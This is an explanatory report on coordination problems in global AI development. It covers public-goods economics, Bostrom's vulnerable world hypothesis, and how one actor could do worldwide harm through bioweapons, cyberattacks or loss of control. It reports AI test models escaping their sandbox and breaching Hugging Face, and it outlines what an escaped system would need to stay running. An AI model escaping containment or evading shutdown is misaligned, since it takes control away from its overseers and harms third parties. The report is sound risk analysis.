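# Coordination problems in global AI development, and how a single actor could affect the whole world

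## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A coordination problem is a situation in which actors who each choose separately reach a result worse for all of them than one they could have agreed on. Countries face such a problem when they overfish a shared sea, or when each waits for the others to cut carbon emissions. Many researchers now describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. Several companies and states are building it, each decides for itself how much care to take, and some of the possible harms would reach every country. In this report, an "actor" is any person, company, group or state that can make a consequential choice about AI.

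In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats global coordination on AI as a political problem, separate from the technical one of making AI do what its makers intend. He describes the political task as making sure that no person, company or government can abuse very powerful AI, and that nobody anywhere loses control of it. If states solved the political problem perfectly, the technical one would be less pressing, because everyone could agree not to run the dangerous experiments.

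Few organisations build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest public models, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Meta and xAI had both regained ground by August but had not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The gap between Chinese and Western models had recently narrowed, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. In October its cyber capabilities matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The revenue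 gap is much wider, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The premises

The case for an early international agreement has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Some harms from AI would be worldwide. They could come from misuse, the deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person or group, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 warned that either could be catastrophic for all humanity, in a statement that Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite leading experts who fear humanity's "marginalisation or extinction". These are judgements about events that have not happened. The evidence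 to set beside them is what current systems can do in biology and cyberattack, and how they behave when supervision fails.

2. One actor, or a few, could cause such harms. Incidents in which one organisation's AI damaged outsiders are the nearest evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. That was a long way from worldwide harm, and how far such an accident could spread is the open question.

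3. Some actors will have both the means and a reason to take the risk. Economic models of competition bear on this, and so does what companies do under pressure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that a firm's own returns come from speed and market share, while society's depend on the capacity to absorb shocks.

4. No country can protect itself alone. A country's laws stop at its border, and the countries most exposed may have no hold over the developer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes Chesterman's remark from 2023 that those with most leverage to regulate AI have least interest in doing so, and the reverse. The relevant evidence is how well national defences work against harm that begins abroad, and whether one country could discover another's secret project in time to respond.

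5. Limits are easier to agree while capable actors are few. This depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, and on how earlier treaties fared.

If all five hold, states should coordinate early, but only the last is a reason to hurry. The first four support coordination at any date. Bengio also sees a need to hurry because nobody knows when AI will match human experts, and laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, say that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be far harder than building them in.

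The claim about small numbers has support in economics, though the reasoning applies to AI only in part. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains why two countries can keep an agreement that fifty cannot. A threat to punish a defector must hurt the defector and be believable, and it is believable only if the other countries would be better off carrying it out. As membership grows, the punishers harm themselves more by withdrawing their cooperation, so the threat becomes less believable. But Barrett counts all the countries that share the benefit, and nearly every country would benefit from AI safety. His result therefore supports the case for early action only if the few states with capable developers can make the agreement among themselves.

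There is also an unstated premise that an agreement would hold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the worry that countries may sign and then carry on through classified programmes or private companies.

### Why an actor would take the risk

The team at AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of courses that BlueDot runs, gives a compact statement of the whole argument. The statement's most recent example is from 2022, so it predates most of the systems now in use. The team presents it as a synthesis of ideas from Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, Allan Dafoe, Toby Ord, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, all of whom had written about catastrophic risk from AI.

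The synthesis starts from the observation that a catastrophe could happen even if only a minority of decision makers choose badly, perhaps only a single actor with good intentions. People might permanently lose their say over the future if one company deployed a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goals, or if a small share of all businesses deployed moderately capable ones. The synthesis then gives four reasons why some actors might take the harmful step, two conditions that would give many actors the chance to take it, and a remedy for each reason and condition.

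| Source of the danger | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Misjudgment: an organisation wrongly concludes that its system is safe | Awareness: inform potential deployers about the risks |
| Winner-take-all competition: losers get nothing, so they have little to lose by cutting corners | Sharing: developers credibly commit to share the gains |
| Externalities: the deployer keeps the benefits and bears a fraction of the added risk | Deterrence: attach political, legal or economic costs to risky deployment |
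| Race to the bottom: each actor hurries because it expects others to be careless | Assurance: let actors show one another that they are holding back |
| Delayed safety: people learn to build powerful AI before they learn to build it safely | Faster safety research |
| Rapid diffusion: many actors soon gain the same dangerous capability | Nonproliferation: slow the spread |

The argument needs only a delay between knowing how to build a system and knowing how to build it safely, provided many actors can act during that delay. It does not assume that AI safety is an extraordinarily hard technical problem. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this fear, in which technology puts the means of mass destruction within many actors' reach. The team also notes the opposite worry, that over-centralised AI development could entrench bad values or authoritarian rule.

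A risk externality is the part of a risk that falls on people other than the actor who takes it. For example, a developer might gain 10 from a release that has a 1% chance of doing 10,000 worth of damage to the world. The expected loss is 100, of which the developer bears 1 and the other 99 are the externality. The developer expects a net gain of 9, so it goes ahead, although the expected result for the world, developer included, is a net loss of 90. With the same gain, the developer would hold back only if it bore more than a tenth of the loss. Bengio compares AI companies in this position with fossil fuel firms, and with drug makers at the time of thalidomide.

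Developers would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, so a gamble with extinction is a bad one even for the developer taking it, if that developer values survival far above any prize. The externality therefore explains gambles with large but survivable harms better than it explains gambles with extinction, which must depend more on misjudgment.

A bad actor is one whose choice does wide harm, whatever the motive. There are three kinds, which differ in how they count that harm in the sum. The developer just described is reckless: it knows the risk and takes it because others carry most of it. A mistaken actor may care about everyone and try to count the full loss, but it estimates the loss at 5 when it is really 100, so it also goes ahead. When several well-meaning actors could each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse. A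 malicious actor wants the harm, or wants to threaten others with it, so it counts other people's losses as a gain.

The distinction matters because each case needs a different remedy. A law that charged developers for all the damage they cause would stop the reckless developer, which would face an expected bill of 100 for a prize of 10. It would do little to deter the mistaken developer, which expects a bill of only 5 and needs an outsider to check its estimate. A terrorist group does not expect to pay at all, so the only effective remedy is to prevent it from getting the means to cause damage.

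*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts the routes to human extinction by what the developers knew and intended. Some teams fail to notice that they have built something people cannot stop, or that its goals are incompatible with human survival. Other people are indifferent to whether humanity survives, and some military or terrorist groups hope to use the system against their adversaries. Two cases fit these categories less well. In one, thieves take a dangerous system from a careful team that never meant to release it. In the other, no single group is to blame, and each group's decision may have looked harmless on its own. Group A runs a powerful system that lacks one key ability, Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and A's system finds and uses the algorithm.

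### When nobody stops the actor, and when everybody copies it

Coordination can break down around a bad actor in two ways, one of which is that other actors may fail to restrain it. Every country would gain if someone did, but the task is a burden, each would rather another took it on, and no world government exists to compel them. Mengesha finds the same pattern in preparations for AI emergencies, where everyone benefits but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity.

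Or the others may come to act like it. Suppose that a rival is certain to make the same risky release, and that a second release adds no danger. Holding back then leaves the developer 10 worse off and does nothing to reduce the expected loss of 100. Even a developer that cared about the whole world's loss might go ahead, particularly if it thought its own version was safer. This is a race, meaning competition in which being first is worth enough that actors give up safety for speed.

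A company that profits because nobody restrains it will fight a new rule, but the same company may want the rule if it feels pushed by its rivals and the rule binds them too. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which firms do support regulation in some circumstances, because common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace.

### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

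The damage one careless actor can do also depends on how everyone's efforts combine. Safety from a worldwide harm is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to such a good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the largest contribution counts, and sometimes only the smallest.

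Pushing a stalled car depends on everyone's total effort. A group of lost walkers needs only one good map, so the best single effort determines the outcome. Security in an apartment building is a weakest-link problem, because one forgetful resident can leave the front door open. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, reviewed by Anomaly (2009), applies these three categories to relations between states. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the standard examples: climate change depends on all countries' total emissions, one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, and eradicating smallpox meant eliminating it in every country, including Somalia, site of the last endemic case in 1977.

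AI safety includes all three kinds of problem. Losing control of a very powerful system and misusing AI to start a pandemic are weakest-link risks, because nine careful developers cannot make up for a careless tenth. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI needs basic safety and monitoring capacity. Harms that build up from many small deployments are more like climate change. Critch and Krueger use the term "AI pollution" for published algorithms and hardware that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. The search for a way to control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, is closer to the asteroid case, since one team's discovery could serve everyone. But getting developers to use that discovery is a weakest-link problem, because a safety method protects nobody from a developer that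 skips it.

Hirshleifer found that when contributions are voluntary, the shortfall is mildest for weakest-link goods, larger for total-effort goods, and worst for best-effort goods. A country can't free ride on a weakest-link good, because no other country can make up for its missing contribution, whereas a country that expects another to find the cure can wait. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this pattern. By Barrett's reasoning, though, one country will probably pay for a best-effort good if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as with the asteroid.

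This is encouraging for AI only if the actors are alike. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, shows why. In its model, P(x) is the chance that a system holds when its least careful member makes effort x, and each extra unit of effort raises P by less than the one before. Everyone values success at 1, and member i has a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort. A member adds effort only while the resulting rise in P, written P′(x), is worth more than that cost, so the group stops where P′(x) equals the highest cost among its members. The best result for the group as a whole is where P′(x) equals the average cost. The two points coincide when all costs are the same. When costs differ, the member with the highest cost sets the level for everyone, and that cost is likely to be higher in a larger group. Weakest-link systems therefore become less reliable as they grow, which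 is a more exact reason than Barrett's for worrying about the number of capable AI developers.

That is the best outcome the members can reach separately. A group can also settle at any lower level of care, down to none, because nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful member. Varian finds that charging whoever causes a failure does not generally solve this problem. A court or regulator has to set a standard of care and penalise those who fall below it, which also gives everyone a level to converge on. The model leaves out the malicious actor, who places no value on the system working.

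AI developers also don't know how much care is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) had experimental subjects contribute to a shared good that required a minimum level of provision, without telling them exactly what the minimum was. The uncertainty did the most harm in weakest-link groups, where the others could not make up for one member's low contribution.

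## When many actors could each cause a catastrophe

Varian found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. The extreme case is a new technology that gives very many people the power to do enormous harm. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology cannot be uninvented. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck.

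Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery for themselves. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities are lost, governments might confiscate all glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informers, house raids and summary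 executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

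1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
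3. Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. That death toll, as a share of humanity, is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in policing and government. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent losses on this scale.

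He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. The more destructive a single use is, the less easy it needs to be. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorist groups would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would need to succeed. An easily made hydrogen bomb destroys only one city at a time, but hundreds of people might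 each build one without coordinating.

A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating, and their motives can be ordinary. From the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could expect to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are instead easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side fired first would suffer relatively little damage, so each would have reason to fire in case the other was about to.

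In a Type-2b vulnerability, no single actor can do much damage, but many actors each have an incentive to do a little. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.

The last kind, Type-0, is an accident caused by a hidden risk. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that seemed safe starts a process that turns the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

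In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, but nuclear scientists did get another calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Suppose Teller's colleagues had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1% and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but would also have feared that Hitler might not. If they had gone ahead for that reason and destroyed the world, Bostrom would class the disaster as Type-2a, even though nobody intended it. He reserves Type-0 for accidents in which the main actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate. More research might prevent an accident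 of that kind, but Teller's colleagues would already have known about the 1% risk and would have needed an assurance that Germany would wait too. Bostrom suggests a race to build superintelligence could put developers in the same position.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose that N actors each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and that they act independently. The chance that a particular actor doesn't cause one is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them do is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

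| Capable actors | Chance of catastrophe within a year | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 100 | 1% | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8 months |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, by the physician John Sotos (2017), uses the same formula to estimate how long a technical civilisation would last. The times in the right-hand column are roughly 0.7/(N × p). Sotos counts only about two people who can end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but he expects biotechnology to raise that number greatly. To estimate how high it might go, he searched a database of medical research and found that up to 180,000 people had each been an author of five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If 10,000 people had the means to end civilisation, and each had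 a one in 10 million chance per year of using them, the accumulated risk would reach 1% in about ten years. His p includes folly, accident and mental illness as well as malice. He had to assume its value, because the database gave him evidence only of people's skills.

The figures in the table depend heavily on the actors being independent of each other. If all 10,000 would respond only to the same trigger, such as a particular war, they would all act or none would, and the yearly risk would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many there were. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody would ever use the technology, and a 10% chance that each actor has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but the risk in the first year is about 10% instead of 63%.

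For a given average p, differences between the actors raise the risk. If one person in the 10,000 is certain to act and the rest never would, the average p is again 1 in 10,000, but the catastrophe is certain. Sotos concludes that his survival times are a best case for any given average. This is true when the actors differ from one another, but not when we are unsure how dangerous they all are.

The formula also assumes that one act is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it took 200 people, each destroying a city, to devastate civilisation, then at the same p about two million people would need that capability for the expected number of attacks to reach 200 a year.

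Capable actors also differ in how capable they are. *Who Should We Fear More* models an attacker who has to complete a chain of steps to release a biological agent, in a world with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. A powerful actor is the most likely source of an attack even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson argue that AI companies worry too much about a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little about states and organised groups. Under this model, their criticism is fair as long as completing the steps remains hard.

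### Four ways to make such a world safe

Bostrom considers four ways to prevent a black ball from causing damage, one of which is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But governments and scientists can slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, they could discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make bomb material easier to produce. This can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence.

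Another approach is to change people's motives. A more peaceful outlook in a few powerful states would make a first-strike world much safer. The apocalyptic residual would be far harder to deal with this way, because for some technologies a single remaining member would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Halving it would help only if it left fewer willing attackers than it would take to devastate civilisation. That number could be anywhere in a very wide range, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive.

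Bostrom puts more weight on the other two, extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Ordinary deterrence doesn't work on people who accept their own destruction, so the police would have to stop them beforehand. He describes an extreme version with deliberately Orwellian names. In this "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system would cost about US$140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

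Policing of this kind doesn't restrain the states that run it, so it can't solve the problem of a safe first strike. Some states might also refuse to adopt it. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that put its citizens' privacy first would leave everyone exposed, which makes this another weakest-link problem. Bostrom therefore thinks that some vulnerabilities would require both policing and a global authority able to make every state do its part. Under the hypothesis, that authority could even be one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

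Surveillance and world government could both do great harm. Surveillance would help despots to suppress rebellions and intolerant majorities to enforce their views, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying what they thought. A world government might be remote and slow to change, and if a vicious ideology took hold of it, there would be no other country left to show that things could be done better. Bostrom acknowledges these risks but does not weigh them against the benefits.

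Bostrom does argue against waiting until a black ball comes into view. A surveillance system like this would take many years to build, whereas there might be only hours or days of warning, for instance if a blogger worked out how to misuse a newly published result in biology. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk of its own. He offers three replies. The designers could require permission from several independent bodies before anyone saw the data. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. And even if the risk of tyranny rose overall, protection from mass destruction might be worth that risk.

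### Is the danger real, and is the cure worse?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts the common claim that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and did not find one, partly because the heaviest weapons need large support teams.

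This is good evidence against a steady slide towards "easy nukes". It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) shows in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and a fire that could consume everything would seem absurd. Yet once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one with a little oxygen and an intense spark. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example doesn't depend on the details. It also shows how an easy route to destruction could exist without having turned up by accident, since a person who understands the subject can go straight to dangerous combinations that random natural processes haven't produced.

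The drawback of this reply is that hardly any historical record could count against the hypothesis. Nielsen agrees that nobody can test it in the usual way, since it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such a technology is extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

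The size of the apocalyptic residual is also in dispute. Bioterrorism has been very rare, which might mean that hardly anyone wants to attempt it. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity mostly to technical difficulty, and holds that many people and groups would be willing if the means were widely available. Bostrom's examples support this view, since both al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. These two organisations show that the residual is not empty, but they are weak evidence of how many individuals belong to it.

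Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and Hanson fears that extreme and unlikely scenarios make bad policy in the same way. For every scenario that supports more government, there may be one that supports less, such as a permanent world tyranny, and it is very hard to weigh the two. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers in global governance as carefully as he looked for new benefits. Bostrom replies that the dangers are already well known and that he never meant to give an overall verdict. This describes his aims fairly, but it means his argument alone cannot justify building either remedy.

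Surveillance might even produce more of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that the membership of the apocalyptic residual can change. He argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims and followers to hate humanity, so a creeping police state could make more people willing to cause mass destruction. Under the formula, a system that stopped nine attackers out of ten but made ten times as many people willing to attack would achieve nothing. Ćirković takes his main example from a novel, Cixin Liu's *The Three-Body Problem*, and doesn't measure how strong the effect is. He proposes working against totalitarian movements and mapping the space of possible technologies, so that people can find the black balls before they draw them.

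Nielsen also isn't sure that any benefit would be worth living under Big Brother, and suspects there are other solutions. He still wants to know whether anyone could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while protecting at least as much liberty as people have now, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He has not yet worked out a design, but he is encouraged that few surveillance systems have ever had much outside oversight, because that leaves obvious improvements to try.

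The most serious objection to a world authority is that it might last forever. Bostrom (2005) coined the term "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races, but "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might never fall.

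*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways that very rapid technological growth driven by AI might lead to a world government. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global institutions to manage the growth and avoid a race. Either way, AI might help keep the resulting constitution in force for an extremely long time.

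The formula for many actors applies here too, with years in place of people. If a world government had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of coming permanently under a tyrant's control, the risk would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Bostrom's safeguards would have to keep that yearly chance very low for as long as the institution lasted, and withstand the people with the most power to remove them. A singleton might preserve different societies within itself, as he suggests, but it would have to keep choosing to do so.

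Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories could screen their staff and keep track of dangerous materials. Such steps would reduce the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, without requiring surveillance of everyone else. They work only while the dangerous technology depends on something scarce, so they would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass, metal and a battery.

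## How one developer, user or government could affect the whole world

An actor would have to get through several steps to do worldwide harm with AI, and other people might intervene at any of them. AI has no known equivalent of Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes", a single simple step that would let one person destroy a city. Researchers mostly discuss four routes. A small group could use AI to help it make a biological weapon or carry out an attack on software that many countries share. A developer could lose control of one of its systems. A state, company or faction could use a lead in AI to dominate everyone else. A rival who feared that outcome could start a war to prevent it.

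*The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a risk catastrophic if it would affect about a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. No AI system has caused harm on either scale. The available evidence is about which of the separate steps toward such harm people or AI systems can already complete.

### A small group makes a biological weapon

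A malicious actor might be a terrorist cell, a sect or one skilled person. To start an outbreak, the attacker would have to obtain or make a pathogen, produce enough of it and release it. If the disease spread easily between people, travellers would carry it across borders without any further action by the attacker. AI could help mainly by providing the knowledge these steps require, so the main concern is people who intend to cause harm but lack the training.

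AI models have much of this knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. o3 scored 44%, while the specialists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own fields. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

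Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Researchers test how much AI helps with uplift studies, which compare volunteers who have an AI model with volunteers who have only the internet. Laws and treaties limit what the volunteers may attempt, so they usually work on harmless substitutes. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, volunteers using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on a written plan for acquiring a weapon, against 25% for the internet-only group. Both groups were small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which 153 beginners carried out real laboratory tasks that together resembled the making of a virus. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, which was not a significant difference.

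Together, these trials suggest that by mid-2025 AI could greatly improve a beginner's plan but not do much for their manual skill. They are weaker evidence about today's models, and about trained biologists, who already have that skill. Experts still disagree about whether AI adds more to the danger from novices or from people with some expertise.

Biologists also use AI models that are trained on biological data and can design new proteins and even whole genomes. One team used such a model to generate a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria. In a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% (about one in seven of all the best-performing tools) were fully open source, so anyone could download them. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

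In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Users can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, includes a warning that dangerous capabilities become infeasible to contain once they have spread.

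The main reason for doubt is that a group still needs equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures. The political scientist James Fearon adds in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that groups that knew how to make the agent may have failed because they couldn't manufacture and deliver a weapon on a large scale. But an agent that spread by itself would remove that obstacle. Fearon is sceptical of most claims about AI and war, yet he thinks that if AI let individuals everywhere make deadly contagious pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

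Governments could make an attack harder by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and could limit its effects with better disease monitoring and ventilation. AI might also speed up vaccine design. But a disease can spread widely before a vaccine is ready. Regulators approved the first covid vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the disease had reached nearly every country.

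### A small group attacks shared software

Two past failures, neither of which involved AI, show how a single source can disrupt many countries within hours.

In June 2017 hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program popular with Ukrainian firms, and hid destructive malware called NotPetya in the program's updates. The US and British governments attribute the attack to Russian military intelligence. The attackers were targeting Ukraine, but they recklessly used malware that copied itself from machine to machine, and it spread through the Ukrainian offices of multinational firms into their worldwide networks. It crippled the Danish shipping line Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and FedEx's European subsidiary, and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

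On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed many of its customers' Windows computers by sending a faulty update to software that has deep access to them. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

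Both failures depended on a supplier that many organisations trusted, and on software that spread faster than people could react and could disable the machines it ran on. The victims recovered, and Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. NotPetya's cost of $10 billion was about an eight-thousandth of the world's output in 2017, so an attack a hundred times as costly would have taken a little over 1%. To kill people on a large scale, an attack would probably have to shut down power, water or hospitals for weeks in many countries at once.

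AI reduces the human work needed for parts of a cyberattack. In the final of a US government contest, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and some they hadn't planted. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. Five months later, OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack.

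The same skills help defenders, because whoever finds a flaw first can patch it. Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped identify a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. It is uncertain which side gains more. Attackers can tolerate failures, but a hospital needs to know that a security tool is reliable before using it, and no standard tests for this exist. Attackers can also run open-weight models offline, where no company can monitor them or close their accounts. Reported attacks have increased, but nobody knows how much AI has contributed, because better detection could account for some of the increase.

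Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect defences to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that earlier tools for finding bugs automatically helped defenders more than attackers. They also argue that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of misuse, so defences are best placed at the targets of attacks. This argument works well for software, because a supplier can send most of its customers a fix within days, but it is weaker for pathogens, because vaccines take much longer to reach people.

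### A developer loses control of a system

In this scenario, the developer is mistaken or reckless, and its system gets outside the developer's network. To do worldwide harm, the system would need computers that the developer couldn't switch off, a way to keep running after people noticed, and the ability to damage many countries at once.

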